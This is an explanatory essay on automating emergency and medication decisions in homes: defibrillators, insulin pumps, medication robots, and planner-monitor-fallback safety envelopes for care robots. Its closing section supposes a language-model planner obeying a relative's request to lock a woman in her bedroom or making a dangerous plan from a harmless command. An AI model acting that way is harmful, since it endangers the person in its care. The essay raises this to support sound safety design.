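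*Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* examined 3,144 decisions by an automated external defibrillator (AED) during 285 real cardiac arrests. The machine recognised 94.9 per cent of the rhythms that needed a shock and correctly advised no shock for at least 99.3 per cent of the others. Its true performance may be a little worse, because the study included only patients for whom it advised a shock at its first reading, which leaves out anyone whose need for a shock it missed at the start.

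Chest compressions can interfere with a defibrillator's reading of the heart rhythm. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* reports that one manufacturer's software detected every case of ventricular fibrillation in undisturbed recordings, but only 72 per cent when compressions disturbed the signal. This is why most defibrillators tell everyone to stand clear while they analyse the rhythm. The defibrillator in the study of 285 arrests has special software for analysing the rhythm during compressions.

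A wearable defibrillator can deliver a shock without a bystander's help. Patients at temporary risk of a dangerous heart rhythm wear it as a vest, usually for weeks or months. *Clinical outcomes during and after wearable cardioverter defibrillator use in Japanese patients* describes how the vest detects the rhythm, sounds an alarm and delivers a shock within about a minute. For most of the Japanese patients, doctors set the response time at 25 seconds for ventricular fibrillation and 60 seconds for a slower dangerous rhythm. A wearer who is still conscious can press buttons to stop the shock. This closely resembles a robot's safety check and no-response window, except that if the wearer doesn't respond, the vest delivers treatment as well as calling for attention.

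*Therapy duration and improvement of ventricular function in de novo heart failure* reports on 1,300 patients who had such a vest. In the first 90 days, 24 of them had a dangerous heart rhythm that lasted. Of these, 17 used the buttons to prevent a shock, and the other seven received a shock they needed. Nine patients received a shock they did not need. Doctors can reasonably accept that ratio, because a needless shock is painful and frightening but a necessary one may save a life.

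It is less clear whether the vest saves lives overall. *Sudden cardiac death while waiting* reports that the main randomised trial, VEST, assigned 1,524 people with weak hearts after a heart attack to wear it for 90 days and 778 to have medication alone. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* reports that 20 of the 1,524 received at least one appropriate shock. *Role of the Wearable Defibrillator in Newly Diagnosed Heart Failure* reports that deaths from dangerous rhythms were 1.6 per cent with the vest and 2.4 per cent without, a difference that chance could explain. It also reports that deaths from all causes were 3.1 per cent with the vest and 4.8 per cent without, but some of that gap came from strokes, which a defibrillator does not treat.

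Many participants left the vest off much of the time, as people do with pendant alarms. Those who wore it did better, but people who put up with a heavy vest all day may take better care of themselves in other ways.

Compression machines automate only the physical work of CPR. A trained crew still diagnoses the cardiac arrest, fits a piston or a tightening band to the chest and switches the machine on. *Physiology-Guided Resuscitation* reports that these machines have not produced better outcomes than manual compressions, although they are useful when there are too few rescuers or the patient is in a moving ambulance. One likely reason is the pause while the crew fits the machine. *Cardiac Arrest* explains that manual compressions give at best 30 per cent of normal blood flow, and that stopping for even a few seconds lets the pressure collapse. Rebuilding that pressure takes several compressions.

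Chest-compression machines may also cause more injuries than manual compressions. *Mechanical and manual cardiopulmonary resuscitation in traumatic cardiac arrest* cites a study in which 29.2 per cent of patients had life-threatening injuries after mechanical compressions and 4.9 per cent after manual ones. Another study found a much smaller gap, with rates of 7.4 to 11.7 per cent after mechanical compressions and 6.3 per cent after manual ones. The review *Abdominal organ injury in cardiac arrest* reports liver injury rates ranging from 1.1 to 29.0 per cent with machines and from 0 to 3.1 per cent without them. The study behind the 29.0 per cent figure had only 32 patients in its machine group, and their resuscitation lasted nearly twice as long, which could account for some of the injuries.

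The table sets these machines beside a robot that finds someone on the floor.

| Machine | Condition it handles | What it measures | What it does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated external defibrillator | A rhythm that a shock can correct | The heart's electrical activity | Advises a shock | Attach the pads and usually press the button |
| Worn defibrillator | The same | The same | Delivers a shock | A doctor prescribes it; the wearer can stop the shock |
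| Compression machine | Cardiac arrest | Nothing that would confirm the arrest | Compresses the chest at a set rate | Diagnose the arrest and fit the machine |
| Robot after a fall | Fracture, stroke, faint, arrest or no injury | Pictures, sound and speech | One of many possible acts | Depends on the design |

Defibrillators were suitable for automation because they deal with one condition, measure it directly and give one standard treatment. Engineers could therefore collect thousands of heart recordings, have doctors label them and count the machine's errors. A robot in a kitchen has no single signal to read or act to perform. Makers who want a robot to treat people would do well to pick one narrow task with those three features and fit the robot with the sensor it needs.

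### Remote operation

A person elsewhere can also make the decisions and control the robot remotely. Atar and colleagues built such a control system for the Unitree G1. The operator wears trackers, cameras follow the operator's fingers, and the robot's arms and hands copy the movements. Foot pedals turn control of the arms on and off, so the operator can shift position without moving the robot.

The robot pressed a mask over a manikin's face with one hand and squeezed a bag of air with the other. It delivered the right volume in 86.7 per cent of breaths but had trouble keeping the mask sealed. When a person held the mask and the robot squeezed with both hands, it delivered the right volume in 93.3 per cent. Three people who did the same task scored 93, 53 and 80 per cent. The robot's operators were not clinicians, which is encouraging if call-centre staff are to do this work. However, the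 trial mainly measured how well the bag was squeezed, and a patient, unlike a manikin, may vomit or struggle.

Surgeons have since tried the same robot. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, 2026), a remotely operated G1 held the camera while a surgeon operated on a cadaver's sinuses. The American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) reports the removal of a pig's gallbladder. In all these experiments, the room was ready, the patient lay in the right place and a human stood by to help. Public demonstrations can also make it unclear who is controlling the robot. WBUR (2026) reports that when Boston Dynamics showed its humanoid Atlas on stage, an engineer was piloting it from nearby.

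In a home, the operator's distance from the robot also causes delay. If the picture and the command together take a quarter of a second, a robot hand moving at 20 centimetres a second travels five centimetres before the operator can see and correct it. That is a minor problem when the robot is opening a door but a serious one when its hand is near someone's neck. The robot can compensate by moving slowly and controlling its own grip. Atar and colleagues' system does some of this, since the operator sets a tool's position and the robot adjusts how firmly it presses.

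The connection to the operator can also fail during a task. A robot that loses contact on its way to the front door can stop, but one that is holding a woman half off the floor cannot stop without harming her. An operator should therefore start only actions that the robot can safely abandon or finish by itself, which for now rules out lifting.

Staffing is fairly manageable. If 1,000 homes each produced two real alerts and 15 false ones a year, the service would receive about 47 alerts a day. At five minutes each, these would occupy one operator for about four hours out of 24. The operator would already be busy when roughly one in six alerts came in, so the service would need a second person on call. Each operator would rarely handle a real emergency, so anyone expected to use the robot's arms would need regular practice, as well as some first-aid training.

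Remote operation also lets a stranger look round a bedroom and move things in it. The camera and arms could stay locked until an alert goes out. The robot could also show a light or give a spoken notice when an operator connects, and record what the operator does. A hacker could do more harm through a robot with arms than through a camera, which is another reason to leave the arms off robots that don't need them.

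A robot can provide much of the benefit without arms. *Impact of a short training* notes that a video link helps dispatchers recognise a cardiac arrest and improve a bystander's compressions. A robot can hold the camera steady while the bystander keeps both hands on the patient's chest.

### An arrest with nobody within ten minutes

The case for a robot acting alone is strongest in a cardiac arrest when no responder can arrive within ten minutes. Without compressions, the person will almost certainly die or suffer severe brain damage, so it is hard to see how the robot could make things worse.

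A robot's chest compressions could harm her if she is not in cardiac arrest. Suppose that they would save as many people as a bystander's, about five in every 100 on the Korean estimate above, and that ten in every 100 people compressed by mistake would suffer a life-threatening injury, roughly the middle of the range for machines. If between a quarter and a half of those injured died, mistaken compressions would kill 2.5 to 5 people in every 100. Under the threshold rule, the chance of cardiac arrest would then have to be at least 33 to 50 per cent before the robot acted. These numbers are rough, since the injury rates come from patients who were in arrest. An unanswered safety check, which indicates a 12 per cent chance, would not be enough. A robot that could also establish that she had stopped breathing normally might well pass the threshold.

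There is a sound argument for a robot to give CPR if it can, but at present it can't. It would have to recognise a cardiac arrest without mistaking the gasps that often follow for normal breathing, get the person on to their back on a firm surface, find the right spot on the chest and press with several hundred newtons, 100 times a minute, until the ambulance crew arrived. Compressions alone rarely restart a heart, so the person would also need a defibrillator. By the time help arrives, many people whose arrest nobody saw have a heart rhythm that a shock cannot correct.

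For people whose doctors already know they are at high risk of cardiac arrest, a wearable defibrillator is better than a robot. It can act within a minute. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* cites a registry of 8,453 patients in which 91 per cent of the device's appropriate shocks succeeded. For everyone else, a robot that detects a possible cardiac arrest helps most by immediately calling an ambulance and the nearest volunteer, and having the door open when the volunteer arrives.

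## Could a robot make medication decisions?

Cheap machines can already hand someone a tablet, which takes far less strength than lifting her. It is harder to decide whether she should take it. For most medicines a doctor has already decided this, so the robot only has to follow the prescription. But prescriptions rarely cover what to do if she feels dizzy, has been sick or can't remember whether she took the morning dose, and a robot that decides for itself in those cases is, to a small extent, practising medicine.

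| Task | What the robot must know | Whose decision it is |
|---|---|---|
| Remind her to take a dose | The time | The prescriber's |
| Help her sort pills into a box | Which pill goes where | The prescriber's; she does the sorting |
| Release a prescribed dose | The time, and who is asking | The prescriber's |
| Block a second dose | Whether she took the first | The prescriber's, unless she lost the first dose |
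| Report a refusal | How much the missed dose matters | Hers and the prescriber's if they agreed a rule; otherwise the robot's |
| Withhold a dose because of symptoms | What the symptoms mean | The robot's, unless a clinician wrote the rule |
| Give an emergency drug | What is wrong with her | The robot's, unless a clinician wrote the rule |
| Change a dose | How well the drug is working | The robot's, unless a clinician set the method and its limits |

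A robot is carrying out a human's decision if a pharmacist could write the whole rule using only the time, the label and a count of doses, but it is making a clinical decision once it has to interpret the patient's condition.

If a robot blocks a second dose simply by counting, a patient who dropped the first tablet down the sink or vomited it up will miss a dose. Someone who misses her epilepsy tablets may have a seizure, and someone who misses her Parkinson's tablets may be unable to get out of a chair, so "If in doubt, don't give it" is not a safe rule for every drug. *Supporting Human Autonomy in a Robot-Assisted Medication Sorting Task* (Wilson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2001 report that traced 26 per cent of admissions at an Australian hospital to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed.

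### Sorting pills with a robot's help

People who take several medicines often sort them once a week into a box with a compartment for each day or time of day. This is hard for someone with Parkinson's disease, which can affect memory and planning as well as movement. *Challenges in Designing a Fully Autonomous Socially Assistive Robot* (Wilson, Tickle-Degnen and Scheutz, 2019) describes a robot that helps with the sorting. The robot, a small humanoid called a Nao, sits across the table from the person. It uses one camera to track the person's gaze and another to count the pills in each square of a grid with seven days and four times of day. It tells pills apart by colour, which works for one blue and one green medicine but would fail with two white ones.

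The robot only talks and points, because the team wanted people to keep control of their own medicines. Levels 1 to 4 of its help come from a scale that occupational therapists use, and the team added level 0:

- Level 0: information, such as telling her that she may begin.
- Level 1: encouragement, such as "OK" or a suggestion to check the grid.
- Level 2: a hint that something is wrong, for example with Tuesday's pills.
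- Level 3: a direct instruction, such as to take the blue pills out of Saturday.
- Level 4: an instruction while pointing at the square.

The software estimates how much help she needs and usually picks the next level of help above that estimate. Suppose the estimate is 1.5 when she puts a blue pill on the wrong day. The robot gives a level 2 hint, and the estimate rises to 2. She moves the pill to another wrong day, so the robot gives a level 3 instruction and the estimate rises to 3. Each correct move then lowers it by 0.1, so she would have to make 11 correct moves before the robot went back to hints.

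Twenty university students tried the system first, half with the real robot and half with an on-screen simulation, and rated it 3.67 out of 5 on average. Ten people with early-to-moderate Parkinson's then tried the real robot and rated it 2.60 on average. They rated the correctness of its help 2.4, while the students rated it 4.3. Technical faults stopped a fifth of each group from finishing.

Part of the gap comes from the task, which required participants to fit the pills around a week of appointments, something most of them never do at home. But seven of the ten also wanted more help than the robot gave, and others found that it spoke too fast or did not repeat itself. One complained that "it wasn't giving me enough information". The team had limited the robot's help to protect people's independence, yet participants rated their sense of control at only 2.5. Vague hints suit a therapist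 who is teaching a skill, but a robot that has detected a misplaced heart tablet should say at once which tablet it is and where it belongs.

The team reported ratings and interviews, which cannot show whether people sorted their pills more accurately with the robot than without it.

### What a dispenser can get wrong

An automatic dispenser already reminds people to take their pills and controls which ones they can reach. Wilson and colleagues describe devices that unlock the compartment with the pills due at that hour and keep the others locked. Someone still has to fill the dispenser and often program it. If that person puts a wrong tablet in each morning compartment for a week, the dispenser will release seven wrong doses. When a prescription changes, the program is also out of date until someone corrects it, a problem that one of the Parkinson's participants raised about the robot.

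A pill dispenser can record that a patient opened a compartment, but not that she swallowed the pills. It also can't count tablets she takes from a bottle in the bathroom cabinet, so it can block a second dose only if it holds her whole supply.

Small error rates matter because people take so many doses. Someone who takes medicine four times a day takes 1,460 doses a year. If a dispenser and the people who fill it got 99.5 per cent right, about seven would still be wrong. Whether that is tolerable depends on the drug. Seven wrong vitamin tablets are a nuisance, but one wrong dose of a blood thinner can cause a serious bleed.

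A missed dose is harder for a machine to handle than one taken on time. Suppose the eight o'clock tablet is still in its compartment at noon. Many tablets can be taken a few hours late, but taking one too close to the next dose amounts to a double dose. A pharmacist can set a cut-off time for each drug. The machine reminds the patient again before the cut-off, and after it keeps the tablet locked and notifies whoever is responsible for the patient's medicines. A robot could also ask why the patient missed the dose, which would help the person notified decide what to do. For plain reminders, a phone may be enough. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that a phone app, Medisafe, helps people take their medicines more reliably, and eight of the ten participants with Parkinson's in the later study mentioned phones, timers or other existing technology.

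### What should the robot do when someone refuses?

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a Nao robot to decide when to tell a human that a patient has refused medication. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes how it works. An overseer, usually a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the most good the drug could do and how long it would take to lose that benefit. The robot brings the medicine and reminds the patient to take it. As time passes, it recalculates how well each possible action would prevent harm, provide benefit and respect the patient's choice. It reminds the patient again when that scores better than leaving him alone, and emails the overseer only when he could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

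The Andersons did not write the rule by hand. They gave a learning program cases on which ethicists agreed, and it produced a general rule that fitted them all. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give one version in numbers. Each action scores from −1 to +1 on preventing harm, −2 to +2 on benefit, and −1 to +1 on respect for the patient's choice. The robot subtracts the scores for staying silent from the scores for notifying, and notifies if any of these conditions holds:

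- Notifying is better by at least 1 on harm.
- Notifying is better by at least 3 on benefit.
- Notifying is worse by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on choice.

For example, a man in a care home is due a painkiller at ten, but he is deep in conversation and tells the robot he will take it later. Waiting would make him slightly less comfortable, so notifying a nurse scores +1 on benefit and staying silent scores −1, a difference of 2. Notifying also scores −1 for going against his choice, while silence scores +1 for respecting it, a difference of −2. None of the conditions holds, so the robot accepts the delay. At eleven he ignores a second reminder, and the pain predicted from the doctor's figures is now severe. The difference on harm has risen to 2, so the robot tells a nurse.

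| Situation | Harm | Benefit | Choice | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten o'clock: he puts the tablet off | 0 | 2 | −2 | Accepts the delay |
| Eleven o'clock: severe pain is near | 2 | 2 | −2 | Tells the nurse |
| Another drug: no harm, but he would lose a large benefit | 0 | 4 | −2 | Tells the nurse |
| Ten o'clock, but he agreed beforehand that the nurse may know | 0 | 2 | 0 | Tells the nurse |

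The story follows the Andersons' own scenario, with scores chosen to fit it. The last row shows a weakness. When notifying the nurse doesn't reduce respect for his choice, the third condition holds even for a missed vitamin, so the nurse would get many pointless messages.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object that the method's rule is only as good as the ethicists' intuitions, and they cite research suggesting that professional intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. The Andersons hold that a machine should not decide by itself in cases where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine can't always abstain, because doing nothing is also a choice. This holds when a patient refuses medication, since the robot either tells the nurse or keeps quiet.

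They also deny that notifying someone violates the patient's autonomy, because a message to the nurse doesn't stop him from doing anything he had planned. It would interfere with his plans only if it led to a penalty, such as the loss of a privilege, and then his informed consent in advance would remove the objection. For that consent to be real, staff should talk the policy through with him, and he should have a realistic alternative to agreeing. The Andersons had counted notification against respect for autonomy in more than one design. Slides hosted by Internet2 (2017) show a robot with seven duties, in which warning the patient lowers the score for respect for autonomy by one point and notifying someone lowers it by two.

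Hooker and Kim's definition is weaker than their remedy, because a man may reasonably object to his daughter learning that he has refused an antidepressant, even if she does nothing about it. Their remedy, agreeing in advance which refusals the robot will report and to whom, would settle most cases more simply than scores do.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a care machine could eventually have a single duty, to secure a good enough level of expected welfare. This duty leads to the same verdict in the Andersons' medication case. In practice, though, their robot is designed for competent adults, while many of the people who most need help with medicines have dementia. The rule also doesn't consider the patient's reasons for refusing. If he refuses because the tablet looks different from yesterday's, he may have caught a pharmacy error, so it is more important to tell the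 nurse his reason than the score.

Other designers want robots to do more than report. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton say in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* that a robot must be able to determine when it is responsible to dispense a drug the patient has not requested. They suggest software that weighs a person's character, the act and its consequences, then classifies each option as obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Their pilot, with 11 older adults and nine care partners, concerned conversation and emotional support, so it provides no evidence that such software could make medication decisions.

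### Insulin pumps that change the dose

Automated insulin delivery is the best precedent for a machine that decides doses. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Without enough insulin, their blood sugar rises, and acid can build up to dangerous levels in their blood within hours. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures or death.

Galeano, Catena Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, describe systems made up of a sensor worn on the skin, a pump, and software that links them. The software typically predicts the glucose level 30 to 60 minutes ahead and adjusts the insulin about every five minutes. Many systems combine the prediction with fixed safety rules. Clinicians and users also set limits on the dose, and if the sensor signal is lost, the pump can return to a preset rate.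 On nearly all systems, the user still has to enter the carbohydrate in each meal.

Three randomised trials compared these systems with pumps that did not adjust themselves in this way, in a total of 149 people aged 60 or over. Time with glucose in the target range rose by six to nine percentage points, or about one and a half to two hours a day. In the largest trial, with 82 people aged 65 to 86, time with low glucose fell from 2.57 to 1.58 per cent, or from 37 to 23 minutes a day. A simpler pump in the same trial, which only suspends insulin when it predicts a low, cut the time to 24 minutes. A machine that could withhold insulin but not increase it therefore provided most of the protection against lows. The full system was better at reducing high glucose.

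A combined analysis of five trials in older adults found that automated insulin delivery lowered the odds of severe low blood sugar by 84 per cent. At least nine in ten participants in the largest trial chose to keep the full system afterwards. People who have no pump may benefit more. In *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, a randomised trial of people aged 2 to 80, participants who started with fairly good control spent about 70 fewer minutes a day with low blood sugar (4.8 percentage points less time) than those on injections. However, their average age was under 40.

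These results are strong for the people who took part, but Galeano and colleagues caution that trials have often left out frail people and those with several illnesses. The largest trial in older adults found the system safe in participants with mild cognitive impairment, but someone with dementia may eat irregularly, forget to enter a meal or pull off the sensor. American guidelines base eligibility on whether the person can operate the system safely, with a carer's help if necessary.

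Recalls show that a well-tested system can still fail, for example because of a faulty sensor. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* (2026), a notice from the American device regulator, covers FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that gave falsely low readings. By 7 January, the maker had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. If such a sensor controlled an insulin pump, the pump would give too little insulin even though its software worked as designed.

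The pump may also fail to deliver the dose the software set. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026) describes Omnipod 5 pods with a small tear in the internal tubing, which lets insulin leak inside the pod, sometimes without an alarm. By 17 April, the maker had linked 476 serious injuries and no deaths to the defect. Estimating the risk to each user would also require knowing how many people wore the devices.

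FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MiniMed 770G System* (2026) covers one of the Medtronic pumps used in the trial that compared pumps with injections. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1751-2026* describes a fault across several series of Medtronic pumps, including the 700 series. Raising the pump above the point where insulin enters the body can deliver too much insulin, and lowering it below that point can deliver too little.

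Software can cause harm by giving a drug when it shouldn't or by withholding one the user needs. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* describes a defect in Tandem pumps that could trigger an unexpected automatic dose. In another Tandem recall, listed by ItsRecalled, the pump could wrongly detect a failure of its vibration motor, which only makes it buzz, and stop all delivery of the insulin the user needs to survive.

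### Could a robot do the same with other drugs?

An insulin pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 small decisions a day, and each can partly correct the one before. A robot that hands over a daily tablet makes one decision a day and can't take the tablet back once the person has swallowed it. A sensor can also measure insulin's effect directly and soon after the dose. Few other drugs that older people take at home combine these advantages.

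| Medicine | What a home device could measure | When a dose change shows | What too much can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Glucose, every few minutes | Within an hour or so | Low blood sugar, seizure, death |
| Blood-pressure tablet | Pressure, with a cuff | Over days or weeks | Dizziness and falls |
| Warfarin, a blood thinner | Clotting, with a finger-prick test | Over several days | Severe bleeding |
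| Levodopa, for Parkinson's | Movement, with a worn sensor | Often within an hour | Involuntary movements, confusion |
| Sleeping tablet | Sleep and movement, roughly | The same night | Confusion, falls, slowed breathing |

Levodopa comes closest to being a drug whose dose a robot could adjust, because it acts quickly and its effect is partly visible. But a sensor may not reliably distinguish stiffness from tiredness, and tablets come in fixed strengths, which limits how finely the dose can be adjusted. A robot that adjusted a blood-pressure tablet after each morning's reading would be changing the dose before the last change had taken full effect. It would do better to collect two weeks of readings, note any dizziness and send both to the doctor.

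The triage tests described earlier give little reason to think that a general-purpose AI model could make up for the missing sensor by reading a list of medicines and asking about symptoms. In those tests, ChatGPT Health sometimes underrated the urgency of even the acid build-up that follows a lack of insulin. Choosing a dose is also harder than judging urgency, because the dose can depend on weight, kidney function and every other drug the person takes, including those bought without a prescription.

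Average scores are a poor guide to whether a model can safely make medication decisions, because one tenfold overdose does more harm than a hundred helpful answers do good. A useful test would give the model real medicine lists with some information missing, then count how often it suggested a dangerous dose and how often it correctly reported that the list was too incomplete to suggest any dose. Until a model does well on such a test, it should prepare questions for a pharmacist rather than suggest doses. For example, it might flag that two boxes in the cupboard both contain paracetamol.

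### Low blood sugar in a confused person

Sometimes there is no time to ask a pharmacist. For example, a man of 79 with type 1 diabetes lives alone and wears a glucose sensor and an automated insulin pump. The sensor reads 48 milligrams per decilitre, well below the usual lower limit of 70. The pump has stopped giving insulin, but the insulin already in his body may keep lowering his glucose. The robot finds him sweating and confused, and he tells it to go away.

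Low blood sugar can cause the confusion behind that answer, so the robot should not treat his refusal as final. But the reading may be wrong, because lying on a sensor can squeeze the tissue around it and produce a false low. A stroke can also look much like low blood sugar. If the reading is right, waiting risks a fall or a seizure, and eventually brain damage, though brain damage usually takes far longer than ten minutes.

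If he can swallow safely, he needs 15 to 20 grams of fast-acting sugar and another check after about 15 minutes. If he can't, he may choke on a drink, so he needs glucagon instead, a hormone that makes the liver release its stored sugar. A trained relative can give it as a nasal spray or an injection. Glucagon often causes vomiting, which is dangerous for a drowsy person lying on his back, and it works less well if he has eaten very little.

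Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that his blood sugar really is low. If it is, sugar he swallows is worth 30 units and glucagon 25. If it isn't, the sugar does 1 unit of harm and the glucagon 10. Choking does 60. With c as the chance that he chokes, the expected values are:

Sugar: (1 − c) × (0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 1) − 60c = 26.9 − 86.9c

Glucagon: 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 10 = 21.5

Giving sugar is the better choice only if the chance of choking is below about 6 per cent. The units are illustrative, but the result fits the first-aid rule that a drowsy person should be given nothing by mouth. Although a sensor can measure glucose, none of the devices he wears can measure whether he can swallow, so that part of the decision needs clinical judgement.

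A clinician can make most of these decisions in advance with a standing order, an instruction to give a named person a particular treatment when set conditions hold. Nurses already work with such orders. One for this man might read:

1. If the sensor reads below 54 and he seems confused, alert his contacts and the call centre at once, without a no-response window.
2. If he is sitting up, answers clearly and can hold a carton himself, bring him one with 15 grams of sugar.
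3. Check again after 15 minutes, with a finger-prick test if somebody is there to do it. If he is still below 70, bring one more carton, then no more without a responder's decision.
4. If he is drowsy, coughing or unable to hold the carton, give nothing by mouth.
5. Leave glucagon to a responder.

The order should also have an expiry date, because it could become dangerous if he starts a new drug or his trouble swallowing gets worse. Since he is confused this afternoon, the robot would send the alert first and bring the sugar only if he could answer clearly. A responder on the video call could judge his speech and swallowing better than the robot, and could overrule the fourth step if he improved.

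A robot that gave glucagon itself would have to place a nozzle in the nostril of a man who might push it away, then turn him on his side if he vomited. Current home robots are far from doing that reliably. But if a neighbour arrives before the ambulance, the robot can tell her where he keeps the spray while the call-centre operator explains how to use it.

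## How can a robot be kept within set limits, and how should it fail?

The standing order for the man with low blood sugar protects him only if the robot keeps to it. The robot's planning software must never bring him a third carton without a responder's decision, however good the reason seems. Designers therefore fix limits in advance and have a separate, simpler program enforce them while the robot runs. These limits form the robot's safety envelope. For the robot in the woman's kitchen, they might look like this:

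| Limit on | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | It may speak, drive, send alerts and switch off the stove, but unlocks the door only on an operator's command | It switches off the stove while she is cooking |
| Places | It keeps away from the top of the stairs, and half a metre from anyone on the floor | It stands where the ambulance crew needs to kneel |
| Speed | It slows down as it gets closer to a person | It drives slowly towards a coat |
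| Force | The gripper lets go if it meets more than a set resistance | It gently hands her the wrong tablets |
| Time | An operator's permission to use the arm lapses after ten minutes | It does harm in the first minute |

Software limits should come second to safer hardware. Under a general machine-safety standard described in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), designers first remove or shrink the hazard, then add protective mechanisms, and finally tell users about the remaining risk. For example, an arm that is too weak to break a wrist can't break one even if its software crashes. The stove cut-off works on the same principle because it can never turn the stove on.

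### A planner, a monitor and a fallback

The software that keeps a robot within set limits usually has three parts. A planner proposes actions, a monitor checks each one against the limits, and a fallback takes over if the planner breaks the limits or stops working.

The planner may be a large neural network, which nobody can test in every situation that could arise in a home. The monitor is much simpler. It might compare one speed with one limit 50 times a second, so engineers can test it thoroughly and sometimes prove that it works. The fallback should be just as simple, and on a wheeled robot it may only have to brake.

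Suppose the speed limit near the woman is 0.4 metres a second and the planner commands 0.6. The monitor can cut the speed to 0.4 and let the robot continue. If the planner sends a command to unlock the front door, the monitor blocks it because there is no milder version. If the planner stops sending commands, the fallback stops the robot.

The monitor has to step in while the fallback can still work, since braking is useless once the robot is touching her. It also needs its own source of information. If the planner and monitor both rely on one camera, and the camera misses her arm, the monitor will miss the planner's mistake. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, lists out-of-date estimates of the robot's surroundings among the hazards. A robot moving toward her at 0.8 metres a second with a half-second-old picture is 40 centimetres closer to her than the picture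 shows. The monitor should treat a measurement that old as missing and stop the robot.

*Physical AI* also describes a method for finding unsafe commands, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Designers consider what happens if a command is missing, is unsafe in the circumstances, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or not long enough. The method can't guarantee a complete list, but it exposes a gap in the arrangement above. A monitor that checks commands can't catch one that the planner never sends. If the planner crashes before it alerts anyone, the robot will stay within its speed and force limits but won't call for help for the woman on the floor.

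The monitor therefore also needs a clock. When a safety check starts, the monitor records the deadline. If she hasn't answered and the planner hasn't sent an alert by then, the monitor sends the alert itself.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

Suppose the robot drives towards the woman on the kitchen floor. Let d be the distance from the robot to the nearest part of her body, and v its speed towards her. The monitor enforces

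v ≤ a(d − 0.5 m)

where a is 1 per second. The robot may drive at 1 metre a second when it is 1.5 metres away and at 0.2 metres a second when it is 0.7 metres away. At half a metre it has to stand still.

If the robot starts at distance d₀ and always drives exactly at the limit, its distance after t seconds is

d(t) = 0.5 m + (d₀ − 0.5 m)e^(−at)

Each second, the gap between the robot and the half-metre line shrinks to about 37 per cent of what it was. The robot keeps getting closer to the line but never crosses it.

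This guarantee assumes that the robot measures distance perfectly and changes speed instantly, and that the woman lies still. A real robot needs time to react and brake. The next table shows what would happen if it made an emergency stop while driving at the limit, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second.

| Distance when the stop begins | Speed limit | Distance needed to stop | Distance left |
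|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.60 m | None; it hits her |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.70 m |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.72 m |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.08 m | 0.62 m |

The rule is least safe when the robot is far away, because the permitted speed rises in proportion to the distance while the braking distance rises with the square of the speed. The envelope therefore needs a top speed. It also needs a margin for measurement error, because a sensor that overestimates the distance by ten centimetres would let the robot come within 40 centimetres of her. *Physical AI* describes a specification with similar allowances for industrial robots that work beside people. Its protective distance accounts for movement, reaction and stopping times, and uncertainty.

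The woman may also move. If the robot is 1.5 metres away and moving at 1 metre a second when she flings out an arm, the gap might shrink to 0.6 metres. The robot needs 0.8 metres to stop, so it would hit her arm. At 0.3 metres a second, it would need only 0.14 metres.

Driving slowly adds only a short delay. Starting three metres away, a robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres a second takes about eight seconds to get within 0.7 metres of the person, compared with three and a half seconds if its top speed is 0.8. The robot can use the extra four seconds to talk to the person, and if it suspects a cardiac arrest, it should send its alert before setting off.

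### Why a safe approach can still be a mistake

The speed rule controls how the robot approaches, but not whether it should approach at all. The robot can follow the formula exactly while getting in the way of a husband who is giving chest compressions, leaving a pan burning behind it, or approaching the woman after she has told it to keep away.

The rule can also block useful actions. If the woman can't quite reach the water bottle the robot is carrying, the monitor will still hold the robot half a metre away, because it can't assess whether moving closer is justified. A designer who wants the robot to hand things over has to write a separate rule for that task, probably with a limit on force.

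Designers can require certain conditions before the robot starts an action. For example, it might approach only after two sensors have both detected a person on the floor and it has sent an alert. These checks help, but they depend on the same uncertain sensing that the planner uses.

An envelope makes the decision to act easier because it reduces the harm of acting needlessly, which lowers the threshold H/(H + B) worked out earlier. Suppose that going to look at her is worth 10 units in an emergency. If a fast, heavy robot does 5 units of harm on average by approaching someone who is fine, it should be at least 33 per cent sure there is an emergency before it sets off. If a lower speed and a softer body cut that harm to 0.5 units, 5 per cent is enough, so the robot can investigate much weaker signs of trouble.

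### When a language model does the planning

If a language model acts as the planner, people can instruct the robot in ordinary words, but this creates two ways to fail. The model may obey a command that it should refuse, such as a relative's request to lock the woman in her bedroom so that she can't fall again. It may also turn a harmless command into a dangerous plan. For example, if the robot is told to keep her warm until the ambulance comes, it might put a blanket down beside the lit stove while it clears a path to her.

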